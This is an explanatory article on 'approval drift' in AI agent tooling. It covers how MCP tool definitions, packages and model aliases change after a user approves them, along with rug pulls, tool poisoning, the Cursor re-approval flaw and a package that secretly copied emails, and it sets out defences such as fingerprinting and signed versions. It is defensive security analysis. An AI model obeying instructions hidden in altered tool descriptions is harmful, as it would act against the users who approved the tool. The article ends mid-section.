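# Approval drift in AI systems when tools, code, models and plans change after sign-off

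## What an approval covers and how it goes out of date

Approval drift occurs when a person approves something that an AI system will use or do, and the approval stays in force after that thing changes. For example, suppose a user connects an AI assistant to an outside weather service on Monday. The assistant's application shows the user a tool called `get_weather`, with a one-line description of its purpose, and the user allows the assistant to use it. On Tuesday, the company that runs the service rewrites the description. The application fetches the new text and, because `get_weather` is already on its list of approved tools, passes the text to the language model without asking the user again. The model relies on such descriptions to determine when and how to call a tool.

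Tuesday's rewrite may be an improvement. Perhaps the company noticed that models kept entering country names and added a note asking for cities. Or perhaps someone added an instruction that the user would have refused on Monday. *MCP Security Notification*, a warning from the AI security company Invariant Labs, describes the hostile version, called a rug pull, in which a malicious server changes a tool's description after the user's side has approved it. An application that stores only the tool's name cannot detect that the description has changed, so it cannot distinguish a helpful change from a hostile one.

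### The vocabulary

An *approval* is a person's recorded decision to allow a particular artifact or action. The *artifact* is the thing approved: a tool definition, a code change, a model version or a plan. The *binding* is what links the approval to the artifact, which may be a name, a version label or the exact content. The *baseline* is the last state of the artifact that a person approved, and any check for change has to compare against it. *Approval drift* occurs when an approval stays in force while its artifact changes. In the weather case, the approval is Monday's click, the artifact is the tool's definition and the binding is the name `get_weather`. The baseline is Monday's text, which the application may already have thrown away.

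"Approval drift" is not a settled term. Code reviewers speak of stale approvals, people who build on hosted models complain of silent updates, and security researchers use several other terms, including "lingering authority" for a permission that outlives the job it was for. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and traced several of these problems to one defect, authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever". Rashidi also found that papers on one form of the problem, races between a check and the action that follows it, neither cite nor share a vocabulary with papers on threats to AI tools. This finding is consistent with the variety of names, but it is weak evidence about the whole field because the two groups contain only six papers between them.

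### The things people approve

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions as well as producing text. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) describes how an agent splits a request into sub-goals, plans a sequence of actions and calls outside tools to perform them. Some agents show the user the *plan*, a list of the steps ahead, and wait for the user to accept it. A *plan deviation* occurs when the agent's actions then differ from that list.

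Many agents find their tools through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the latest version is dated July 28, 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, describes three participants in the standard. The host is the application a person uses, the server provides the tools, and the client is a connector inside the host that communicates with one server. The server supplies a *tool definition* for each tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the definition consists of a name, a description, a schema for the inputs and, optionally, details such as a display title and annotations about the tool's behavior. The *handler*, the program that runs when the tool is called, is on the server and is not part of the definition.

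Programmers save their work as *commits*, each a recorded state of the code with its own identifier. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a shared code base, and many teams require a second person to approve it before it is merged. The author can often add commits after that approval, and an approval that still counts after new commits are added is stale.

Language model providers give each model a name that customers put in their requests. A *model alias* is a name that the provider may switch to a new model, while a *model snapshot* is a name meant to stay with one model. A customer who tested and approved the model behind an alias in March may be using a different model in May without having changed any code.

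A *cryptographic hash* function turns content of any length into a short value of fixed length, the content's *fingerprint*. Changing a single comma produces a different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can in practice construct two different pieces of content with the same one. Comparing fingerprints shows whether content has changed, but not whether the change was a corrected typo or a new instruction. To *pin* an artifact is to accept only one exact version or fingerprint of it.

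### Three ways an approval and its artifact come apart

The content can change under the same name, as the weather tool's description did. The operator can edit the content or point the name at something else, as happens with a model alias. The effect is the same for someone who has only the name. The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) text on tools allows a server's set of tools to change over time and recommends that servers notify clients that have subscribed to such notices, but it doesn't include a step for the user to approve the changed definition. It does recommend that a person should always be able to refuse an individual tool call, but a user who sees a familiar tool name in the confirmation box has little reason to suspect that its definition has changed.

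The approved content can also stay the same while its behavior changes. Suppose the weather company at first answers each request from its own database and later, after a redesign, also forwards the user's location to an advertising partner. The tool definition is identical, its description is still true, and its fingerprint matches the baseline. But the approval no longer has a sound basis, because the user cared about what the tool does and treated the definition as evidence of that. Whether the redesign counts as changed content depends on what the approved artifact includes. If the user had approved the handler's code too, a fingerprint of the code would reveal the change. But users of a remote service can seldom see its code, so this form of drift is hard for them to rule out.

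An approval can also go out of date because circumstances change before it is used. For example, an agent sees that a user is free on Thursday at ten and proposes a meeting, and the user approves. Before the agent sends the invitation, a colleague takes the slot. The plan is unchanged, but the user approved booking a free hour, which it no longer is. Calling this approval drift stretches the definition a little, since the artifact in the narrow sense hasn't changed, but as in other cases of drift, the decision on record no longer fits what is about to happen.

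Lilienthal and Hong studied this last pattern in agents, with or without a human approval between the steps. They took 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work from an existing test suite and checked by hand whether an early step read some state that a later step assumed was unchanged. They found this in 56 of the tasks. The share is high partly because they had first removed tasks with a single tool call, where no such gap can arise, and because they counted any task that a change could upset, regardless of how often one would. The result therefore doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong, but it does suggest that agents normally read first and act later. Their definition covers changes made by an adversary or by any outside process, including the colleague with the calendar.

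### The origin of the idea in operating-system security

Computer scientists have known about the interval between checking and acting since the 1970s, and call it the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*. *Portably Solving File TOCTTOU Races with Hardness Amplification*, by Tsafrir, Hertz and colleagues, credits McPhee with first describing it in 1974. McPhee was concerned with operating systems that run several programs at once, where one program validates some values, another deliberately alters them, and the first then carries out an operation that is no longer valid.

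*Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the version of this problem closest to approval drift, in which a Unix program is written as if a name will always refer to the same object, when that can change. In its standard example, a program runs with full administrative rights on behalf of an ordinary user and has to save data to a file. The program first checks whether the user may write to the file with a given name, then opens the file with that name. The program keeps only the name between the two steps, and Unix looks it up afresh each time. If the name has come to point to a different file in between, the program opens a file it never checked.

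Bishop and Dilger set two conditions for a flaw of this kind to be exploitable. There must be an interval between two operations where the second relies on the first (the programming condition), and someone untrusted must be able to change what the name refers to during that interval (the environmental condition). The same program can therefore be safe in a folder that only trusted people can alter and unsafe in one that anyone can alter. With AI tools and rented models, the environmental condition is nearly always partly met, because the operator of the service controls what the name refers to and the person who approved it does not. Whether that matters depends on how much one trusts the operator and how well the operator guards the server.

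Unix also offers a stronger form of reference, the file descriptor. This is a handle that the operating system connects directly to a file when a program opens it, and no other program can redirect it. Checking and using the file through the same descriptor therefore prevents a re-pointed name from substituting a different file. The file's contents can still change, however. Bishop and Dilger note that either the binding or the object itself can change, and that where a program reads a file, altering the contents is enough to do harm. Similarly, a version label in an approval works like a descriptor only if the publisher keeps it attached to one release, and even then the approver depends on the publisher not to change the release. A fingerprint of the exact content removes that dependence for whatever content it covers.

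Bishop and Dilger built a prototype that scanned programs for suspicious pairs of operations and found a flaw nobody had reported, but they also showed that finding every such flaw is unsolvable in general. Tsafrir and colleagues cite a count of 20 public security advisories about such flaws between 2000 and 2004, 11 of which involved an attacker gaining full administrative rights. Programmers had taken some comfort in the fact that the interval usually lasted only milliseconds, until other researchers showed that an attacker could often prolong it.

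With human approvals, the interval between approval and use is long. A user may approve a tool once and rely on it for a year, which leaves ample time for both legitimate maintenance and malicious changes. The remedies used in software apply only partly to human approvals. A program can repeat a quick check immediately before acting, or combine the check and the action into one indivisible step. A person cannot reread a tool definition before every call, and standing approvals exist largely to spare people that work. A machine can, however, repeat the narrower check of whether the artifact still matches the baseline.

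### Failures that are not drift

Some approvals are wrong from the start because the tool is already harmful when a person approves it. Rashidi reports on a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers in which 7.2% had conventional security vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed tool poisoning, meaning malicious instructions in a tool's own description or other metadata. Because the study surveyed the servers as they stood, it can't show whether the malicious instructions were added before or after anyone's approval. If they were there at approval, comparing the tool with its baseline will never flag them, because the baseline contains them, so only a better first review helps.

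In other cases the artifact has not changed, but the person was misled about it when they approved it. Invariant Labs found that the confirmation step for a tool call could show users little more than a simplified name and hide the call's inputs. In Cursor, an AI code editor, even the extended view hid part of the input, including a secret login key. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users the inputs before making a call, which would address this if applications followed it. If a user agrees to a summary and the system records that they approved the full content, the record overstates what they approved.

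Bad first approvals and misleading displays can occur together with drift. A tool may have a misleading description on Monday and a worse one on Tuesday, and if the new approval request shows the same thin summary as the old one, the approver will repeat Monday's mistake. But these failures require different work from drift, because they are problems of review and interface design that would exist even if software never changed.

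### Record, detect, decide, re-approve

Keeping an approval valid takes four steps. First, the application records what the person approved, in enough detail to compare it later with what is in use. For the weather tool, that means Monday's full definition or its fingerprint, along with who approved it and when. Second, the application checks for changes by comparing the current state with that record before relying on the approval, since a matching name is not enough.

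Then a person or a rule has to decide whether the change is material, meaning that it could have altered the original decision. For example, a new input asking for the user's home address is material, but a corrected spelling is not. A fingerprint does not help with this step. A rule that is too strict will send people trivial edits to review, while one that is too loose will let hostile changes through. The last step for a material change is re-approval, a new human decision about the artifact as it now stands. The person deciding will usually be in the middle of something else and may have already answered several such requests that day.

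## Recording exactly what was approved

An application's ability to detect later changes depends on what it stored at approval, and most of all on how it bound the approval to the tool.

### Names, version labels, fingerprints and signatures

| Binding | What a match proves | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The server offers something under the approved name | Everything else about the tool |
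| Version label | The publisher gives this release the approved number | The content, if the publisher reissues the release, and any code the release fetches from elsewhere |
| Fingerprint | The content it covers is identical to the approved content | Anything outside that content, such as the code on a remote server |
| Publisher's signature | The holder of the publisher's key signed this content | The content, because the publisher can sign a new version |

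Systems commonly tie an approval to a tool's name. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) found in *SchemaCaps* that the code editor VS Code derives an MCP tool's identifier from its name, so an approval still applies after the tool's definition is rewritten. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also describes permission rules that match tool names, though they did not run Claude Code to check. A name can also disappear and return with different content. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) counted 778 returns of names to the official registry of MCP servers over about three months, 43 of them with a changed entry. The registry ties each name to a GitHub account or a web domain, so a stranger would have trouble taking one over.

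A version label is more specific, but a remote server's version is only a string that the server reports about itself. Installing the same release of a package in March and in May can also result in different code, because most packages depend on others, whose versions may have changed. To see old releases as they originally were, Ameur and colleagues installed each one with the dependencies available on its publication date. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a server that loads its main code from an outside host. Whoever controls that host can replace the code without changing the version label.

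A publisher computes a *signature* from the content with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. A valid signature on the weather tool's definition shows that the weather company signed it and that nobody has altered it since. But the company can validly sign both Monday's text and Tuesday's. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a draft proposal for signing MCP messages and tool definitions, acknowledges that a malicious operator can validly sign its own harmful definition. If an application accepts anything the company signs, the user is approving the company rather than a particular tool. That may be reasonable for an employer's internal servers, but it is a broader decision than the one the user made on Monday. *ETDI* (2025) proposes combining signatures with new approvals, so that publishers sign versioned definitions and users approve every new version.

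### From a tool definition to a fingerprint

Suppose the weather server sends this definition on Monday:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather for a city",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "city": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
}
```

The definition is in JSON, which stores data as named fields. The server could send the same definition an hour later without the line breaks, or with the description before the name. A program reading the two versions would treat them as equivalent, but their hashes would differ because a hash function works on the exact bytes. So before hashing, the application rewrites the definition in a *canonical form*, a single fixed way of writing any given piece of data.

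Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *RFC 8785*, define a canonical form for JSON. Their document is informational and not an official internet standard, but several open-source programs implement it. The rules remove whitespace between elements and sort the fields by name at every level, including fields nested inside other fields. Lists keep their order. Numbers and special characters each have one permitted spelling, and the output uses the UTF-8 text encoding. Monday's definition becomes a single line:

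```json
{"description":"Get the current weather for a city","inputSchema":{"properties":{"city":{"type":"string"}},"required":["city"],"type":"object"},"name":"get_weather"}
```

The application computes F1, the SHA-256 hash of that line. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function with a 256-bit output, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. When the user approves the tool, the application stores both F1 and the line.

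On Tuesday the company changes "city" to "town" in the description. The application fetches the definition, puts it in canonical form by the same rules and hashes it again. The result, F2, doesn't match F1, so the application can block the tool until someone has reviewed the change. If the company had just moved the description above the name, the canonical line would have been the same as Monday's and the hash would have been F1.

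This works only if both programs write the same data in the same way. Sharif gives the example of the number 1.0, which JavaScript normally writes as `1` and Python as `1.0`. RFC 8785 settles that case, but some harmless differences still change the fingerprint. Reordering the list of required inputs changes it, even though the tool accepts the same inputs. So does storing an accented letter in a different way, even though it looks the same on screen. These differences will cause occasional false alarms, but ignoring them would be riskier, because invisible characters are one way to hide instructions from a human reader.

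Bharti ran into a related problem with a scanner that used a language model to judge the descriptions in the MCP registry. The scanner stored each verdict with the SHA-256 hash of the description it had judged. When Bharti later compared 18,543 verdicts with the current registry, 781 appeared to rest on descriptions that had since changed. In 34 of those cases the description had not changed. The hashes differed because the scanner had stripped whitespace before hashing, while the later check hashed the raw text. The verdicts came from a model, but a record of a person's approvals would fail in the same way.

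RFC 8785 would not have prevented the mistake, because it removes whitespace between JSON elements but not inside strings. Bharti recommends reproducing the original program's exact steps or calling its code. Storing the method's name and version next to each hash also helps, because anyone who later writes a new checker will know which method was used.

### What a partial fingerprint misses

Suppose the application had hashed only the tool's name and description, and the company then added an input called `home_address` without changing Monday's description. The partial fingerprint would still match, so the application would report no change, even though the model might now fill in the user's address. A fingerprint of the whole definition would have changed.

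The scanner mcp-scan, from Invariant Labs and the security company Snyk, had this gap because it hashed only the tool's description. It used MD5, an older hash function for which people can construct two texts with the same hash. Ameur and colleagues ran the scanner against a test server that kept a file-reading tool's name and description but removed a restriction on its input and added a field for an outside web address. The scanner gave no warning. Its developers later removed the description check.

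Ordinary releases change inputs too. Desktop Commander is an MCP server with a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.35, the developers, apparently without ill intent, gave that tool an input called `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command. Ameur and colleagues point out that a rule about permitted commands written for one interpreter may no longer control what runs once the agent can choose another.

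An approval record can omit more than inputs. GenMCP, a programming library for the protocol, lists eight fields in the July 2026 format for a tool: the name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema, annotations and a field for other metadata. The hash in Sharif's proposal covers the name, description, input schema and the author's web origin. It leaves out the title, which users may see in place of the name, and the annotations, which can include a hint that the tool only reads data. If an application skips the confirmation box for read-only tools, changing that hint affects whether the user sees the box.

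Hashing the whole definition is the safer default, but it produces more alerts about minor changes such as a new icon. Hashing each part separately makes those alerts easier to sort. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for software that sits between agents and tools, specifies one hash for the description and another for the input schema, so an alert can show which one changed. If the icon field holds a web address, even a hash of the whole definition covers only the address, and the picture can change without changing the hash.

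### The rest of the record

A matching fingerprint shows that the content is the same as when the application stored the fingerprint, but it doesn't show that anyone approved the content. Microsoft's fingerprint record contains the tool and server names, the two hashes, the times the software first and last detected the tool, and a version counter, but it has no field for an approver. In Sharif's scheme, the application stores a tool's hash the first time it encounters the tool, and a permitted but discouraged setting automatically replaces the hash whenever the tool's definition changes.

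Both designs can detect a change, but the state they store may be the last one the software read, not necessarily the last one a person approved. Suppose an application reports Tuesday's change and immediately overwrites F1 with F2. On Wednesday it finds no difference, because the unapproved text has become the baseline. To avoid this, the application should replace the baseline only when a person approves the new version.

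US food and drug rules that predate AI agents cover part of what an approval record needs. eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations* requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. These details must be readable on screen or in print. A neighboring rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires each signature to be linked to its record. The meaning of an approval also matters for tools, because "allow once" and "always allow" are different decisions even when the same person makes both about the same text.

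For the weather tool, a usable record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who approved | Dana Ortiz |
| When | Monday, 09:14 UTC |
| Decision | Allow repeated use |
| Artifact | `get_weather`, with the server's web address |
| Fingerprint | F1, SHA-256 of the whole definition in RFC 8785 form |
| Full text | Monday's canonical line |
| What the screen showed | Name and description, with the inputs collapsed |
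| Purpose | Planning a trip to Lisbon |
| Valid until | The end of the trip |

The record should include the server's address because two servers can offer tools with the same name. It should also include what the screen showed Dana. She never saw the inputs, so without that entry the record would overstate what she approved.

Online payments provide a more developed model. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how an AI agent can prove that a user authorized a purchase. The merchant signs the exact contents of the checkout. A trusted screen shows the purchase to the user, who signs an authorization containing the checkout's hash, and the merchant recomputes that hash before completing the sale. The user's signature is evidence of approval, unlike a publisher's. AP2 also requires the trusted screen to run on deterministic code, because a language model could misstate the purchase.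 In a dispute, the signed documents can be evidence of what the user saw, though not of how carefully the user read it.

AP2 also covers purchases made while the user is away. It recommends that these authorizations expire as soon as the task allows, and it ties each one to a particular agent's key so that another agent can't use it. An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last, but it doesn't adequately replace comparing content. Of the 747 verdicts in Bharti's study that actually rested on outdated text, only 13 had passed their expiry date. The purpose is harder for software to enforce than a date, since someone has to judge whether a given call is part of planning a trip. Recording it still helps the next reviewer see why Dana wanted the tool and whether that reason still applies.

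The full text belongs in the record because nobody can recover it from the hash. If the application kept only F1, it could show Dana on Tuesday only two 64-digit strings that don't match. The server has already replaced Monday's text, so she would have to review the whole definition again without knowing that one word had changed. With both texts, the application can highlight "city" and "town" and mark any invisible characters. A program can also use the old text to check whether the new definition accepts inputs that the old one refused.

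A tool definition is small, so storage is rarely a reason to discard it. Privacy can be a reason, especially when the artifact is a plan or a purchase. Keeping only the hash offers weaker protection than it appears to, because anyone who can guess a short text can confirm the guess by hashing it. AP2 addresses this by requiring the merchant to use a signature that varies each time and including that signature in the hashed data.

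The record also needs protection, since anyone who can edit the baseline can make a changed tool appear unchanged. Ameur and colleagues built a program that sits between the agent and the server and writes a signed entry for every decision. A hash links each entry to the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. This protects one user's log, but it can't reveal that a server is showing different definitions to different people. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) suggests a public, append-only log of tool schemas, which could expose such differences, but presents it as a design idea that would need further specification and review.

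### Artifacts the user cannot fully fingerprint

Code is the easiest of the four kinds of artifact to record, since the user or a trusted host usually has all of it. The fingerprint of a tool installed on the user's machine can cover the program files and the exact versions of their dependencies as well as the definition, while that of a remote tool can cover only the definition. Ameur and colleagues staged a case in which a server changed its behavior but kept the same input schema. Every rule they compared let the change through, including one that rejected any altered definition.

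Detecting that kind of change requires evidence about what the tool does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that applications check whether tools match their descriptions before offering them to a model, and disable or avoid any that don't. Test requests can catch some mismatches, such as a weather tool that starts returning forecasts when asked for current conditions. They would not catch the redesign that forwards the user's location to an advertising partner, because the answer could look the same. The application can reduce the damage by sending only a city name instead of the precise location.

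With a hosted model, the customer usually has no access to the model's files and can record only its name, the settings and a sample of its answers. Hashing the answers doesn't help much, because the same model can word an answer differently each time. Detecting a new model therefore takes statistical tests on many answers.

A plan in ordinary language can be recorded exactly and still leave open which actions were approved. The user can hash "book a quiet restaurant near the office for Thursday" and confirm later that the agent is still working from that sentence, but hundreds of bookings would fit it, so the actions have to be checked as the agent takes them. For purchases made while the user is away, AP2 has the user approve a set of constraints in advance instead of one exact purchase, and ordinary code tests the finished checkout against each constraint. This works for a maximum price,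 but whether the restaurant is quiet is still a matter of judgment when the agent books it.

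## Tools that change after a user approves them

Storing a tool's full definition helps only if the application compares it with the current definition before relying on the tool, and MCP mostly lets the application decide when to compare them.

### How a definition reaches the model

In the Model Context Protocol, a client sends a server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a definition for each tool, which the host passes to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request. The protocol's format for this request includes the tool's name and inputs but no version or fingerprint of the definition the model read. If the definition changes after the client fetches it, the server will still accept a call based on the old one, as long as the name and inputs remain valid.

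A user might approve a tool when adding its server, when the model first tries to use it, or before each call. MCP recommends confirmation prompts but doesn't specify when they should appear. *ETDI* describes a typical sequence in which the application may ask for approval the first time it encounters a tool's name or identifier. If the user then picks "always allow", later calls under the same name go through without another prompt.

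A later `tools/list` answer can differ for ordinary reasons, such as the company correcting a description or adding a tool. The answer may also depend on the user's credentials, since a server may list only the tools that their login permits. If Dana's employer widens her access, new tools can appear in her assistant even though nobody edited the tools. MCP forbids answers that vary from one connection to the next, or as a side effect of earlier requests on the same connection. A malicious server could break that rule, and a single client cannot verify that other clients receive the same list.

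Clients also reuse lists they fetched earlier. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to attach a lifetime to each list, during which the client can reuse its copy. The lifetime is only a hint, and the server may change its tools before the lifetime ends. Suppose the client fetches the weather tool's definition at 10:00 with a lifetime of five minutes, and the company rewrites the description at 10:02. If the assistant shows an approval box at 10:04, the user may approve text that the company has already replaced. The application can reduce this risk by fetching the definition again just before it shows the box.

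Clients can also subscribe to messages about changes. These messages don't name the tool or describe the change, so the client has to request the tool list again and compare it with the old one. An operator who plans a harmful change can choose not to send a message, and some clients ignore the messages they receive. According to *MCP*, a feature request on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, Cursor's command-line agent didn't fetch the list again until the user restarted the session. A client that ignores the message still receives the new description at the next restart.

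### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, someone deliberately uses this ordinary update path to make an approved tool harmful. The operator may have planned this from the start, or an intruder may later take over an honest company's server or publishing account. Either way, the original review was sound, and the new version reaches the user the same way a bug fix would.

The change can be in the tool's definition, where it influences the model directly, or only in the handler. *ETDI* gives a hypothetical example of a changed handler. A user approves a tool that downloads a new desktop wallpaper. Weeks later, the operator makes it also search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. The user still gets a new wallpaper and sees the same name and version number, 1.0.

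The package postmark-mcp, distributed on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, let agents send email through the Postmark service, although Postmark had not published it. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported that the package had worked normally for fifteen releases before version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of every email to an address outside the user's control. The change was in the code that sends the mail, so the tool could keep its name, description and inputs, and a fingerprint of that definition would still have matched. Users who updated automatically received the altered code, while those who had pinned an earlier release did not.

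### The Cursor flaw CVE-2025-54136

In Cursor, the weak point was the application's own record of the approval. A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, with each server's name, the command that starts it on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Teams often keep this file with their shared code, so anyone who can edit the code can also edit the server entries.

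Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136*, a report from the security company Check Point, that Cursor asked the user to approve an entry only once and tied that approval to the entry's name rather than its command. If a colleague, or someone using a colleague's account, later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking again. Both of Bishop and Dilger's conditions held, because Cursor relied on an earlier check and other people could change what the name referred to.

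Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes didn't specifically mention the flaw, so Check Point tested the new version. It found that any edit to an entry, even an added space, now brought the approval box back, and the edited entry couldn't take effect until the user approved it.

The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. An attacker needed permission to change code on a branch the user was working on, or a way to write files on the user's machine. In an assessment included in the entry and dated August 4, 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed exploitation as "none". Check Point published its report a day later, so the assessment can't show whether anyone used the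 flaw after that.

Cursor's rule of asking again after an added space is stricter than it needs to be. A comparison in canonical form would ignore a space between two fields, because it doesn't affect what runs. But the rule is simple, and developers probably edit these entries too rarely for the extra questions to be much of a burden. A more important limit is that the comparison covers the command in the entry, but not the program that the command starts or the tool definitions that the program sends once it is running. If either changes and the entry doesn't, the entry still matches.

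### How often tools change

To measure how often servers change, Kraishan (2026), *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole official MCP registry in August 2026. It contained 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, the oldest from September 2025. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared each version's description, packages to install and remote server web addresses with those of the next version. At least one of the three had changed in 51.1% of these servers. In 40.6% of them, Kraishan found what he calls a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed.

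Kraishan's 40.6% figure counts every rewritten description as silent drift. Of the 8,900 servers, 36.4% had a rewritten description, so most silent drift consists of people editing a listing. The listing describes the server as a whole, and the registry doesn't store definitions of individual tools. None of the 72,606 records contained one, so the census can't show how often the text that models read had changed. It also can't show changes in servers that published only one version. The 4,547 servers with any recorded change make up 21% of the full registry.

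A change of host is more worrying for approvals. Kraishan found that 370 servers, or 4.2% of those with several versions, had moved a remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, such as a company changing hosting providers, and doesn't claim that any were malicious. But a registry entry for a routine move looks the same as one for a takeover. A client that saved the old address would keep calling it, while one that looked the address up again would send the user's requests to a host the user had never approved.

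Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. The data don't establish Kraishan's conclusion that a typical user's review at installation is out of date the same day, because the registry records when developers publish versions, not when users install them. Many of the early changes may be developers correcting a new listing within hours. Someone who installed such a server a month later would have reviewed the corrected version.

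Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses. Among those with several versions, servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that silent changes and weaknesses both reflect a less careful development process, which would make frequent changes a warning sign that is easy to check. Project size may explain part of the association, because larger projects could release more often and also give a scanner more code to flag, and the comparison didn't adjust for size. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were correct.

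The scan found no overt tool poisoning, whereas the earlier study of 1,899 servers that Rashidi cites found it in 5.5%. The two studies used different detectors, which Kraishan notes can produce very different rates. Kraishan's scanner looked for fixed patterns of wording and could miss disguised instructions. It also recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, so it had no definitions to check for many of the servers. The result is reassuring about crude instructions in published code, but it has little bearing on rug pulls by remote servers, whose operators can send a definition that appears nowhere in the public code.

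*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, with 6,436 distinct tools. Developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the earliest versions by the time of the latest ones, and had withdrawn another 22.1%. The modified tools are more relevant here, because an approval tied to a tool's name would have continued to apply after the definition changed. An approval for a withdrawn tool has nothing to run unless someone reuses the name. The figures cover each server's whole history, so they don't give a monthly rate.

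Ordinary updates can also change what an agent does. Liu and colleagues used a language model to simulate updates to 123 servers, then gave agents the same tasks before and after. Task completion scores fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, both now older models. Adding or modifying tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones had little effect. The researchers found the simulated updates similar to real ones. Users who approved a tool because it worked well therefore have some reason to care about ordinary updates as well as attacks.

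There is less evidence about how often behavior changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same requests to 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, keeping the server versions fixed. The answers of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools, whose answers changed with the weather. A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted until, by day 55, its answers no longer resembled the original ones. The last three changed after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because the installer chose a newer release of a library they depended on. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of the seven. The sample is small, but it shows that a tool's behavior can change even when its version number stays the same.

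### What the defenses catch

Most changes to approved tools are apparently maintenance, so a useful defense has to detect them without treating each one as an attack. The main proposals check different things:

| Change | Pinned definition | Signed versions with re-approval | Pinned package on the user's machine | Tests of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server sends a new definition | Detects it | Detects it | Keeps the old definition if it is part of the package | Miss it if the answers stay the same |
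| The publisher changes the handler but not the definition | Misses it | Detects it only if the publisher declares it | Keeps the old handler | Detect it if a test reaches the change |
| A library changes under the same release | Misses it | Misses it unless the publisher declares it | Misses it unless the pin covers libraries | Detect it if a test reaches the change |
| The tool starts copying data elsewhere but answers as before | Misses it | Misses it if the publisher conceals it | Keeps the old handler | Miss it |

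### Pinning in the client

The application can pin a tool's definition without help from the server. Each time it receives a new list of tools, it repeats the fingerprint comparison and withholds any tool that no longer matches until the user decides again whether to approve it.

The application has to make the comparison before it passes the list to the model. A harmful description can influence the model as soon as the model reads it, so blocking the tool only when the model tries to call it would be too late. Added tools need the same check. If approving a server automatically admits every tool added later, an operator can leave the approved definitions unchanged and put the harmful text in a new tool. Liu and colleagues found that additions were among the most common changes, so the application will also ask users about many harmless tools.

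In an organization, a gateway between the agents and the servers can make the comparison for everyone, as in Microsoft's draft specification. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for another gateway, requires an administrator to approve each new fingerprint. Its developers decided against accepting the first fingerprint automatically because they considered it a security risk. They let each organization choose whether to log a mismatch, issue a warning or block the tool, since immediate blocking would have made the gateway harder to adopt. With logging alone, the changed tool keeps running even if no one has read the log entry.

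Pinning a tool's definition can't reveal a change to its handler. Kraishan recommends also pinning the host of a remote server and the fingerprint of an installed package. These pins would expose a move to another host or a replaced package, but an operator can still put new code on the same host. Comparing definitions also doesn't stop calls that the user approved before the handler changed.

### Signed versions with re-approval

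An *ETDI* client first verifies the publisher's signature on a tool definition and rejects the tool if verification fails. It then looks up the version the user last approved. If the version number is the same but the content hash has changed, the client logs possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again. It also asks for approval again if the version number is higher.

The signature protects against someone who takes over a server without obtaining the publisher's signing key. A client that only pins definitions would show the intruder's new text to the user, who might accept it as a routine update. An *ETDI* client would reject the text without asking the user. The signature doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

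Under the published *ETDI* procedure, when a server offers a version older than the approved one, the client logs a warning and local policy determines whether to allow, warn or block. Unless that policy intervenes, the client then stores the older version as the approved one without asking the user. An application that adopts *ETDI* should therefore require a new decision for lower version numbers too, since an old release may have flaws that a later one fixed.

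*ETDI* also proposes a partial check on the handler. A publisher can include in the tool's definition a hash of its interface contract, a formal description of the requests that the service behind the tool accepts and the answers it gives. If the contract changes, so does the definition, and the client asks the user to approve the tool again. But a handler can do something new without changing the form of its requests or answers. The wallpaper tool, for example, could start uploading documents under the same contract. *ETDI*'s rules would require the publisher to issue a new version, but the client couldn't detect a publisher's failure to do so.

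The design has sample code and a written security analysis, but it has not been measured in a trial with users. It also depends on many publishers and applications adopting it. A client could require signed definitions today, but it would have to reject most existing tools or make exceptions for them.

### Version rules in the registry

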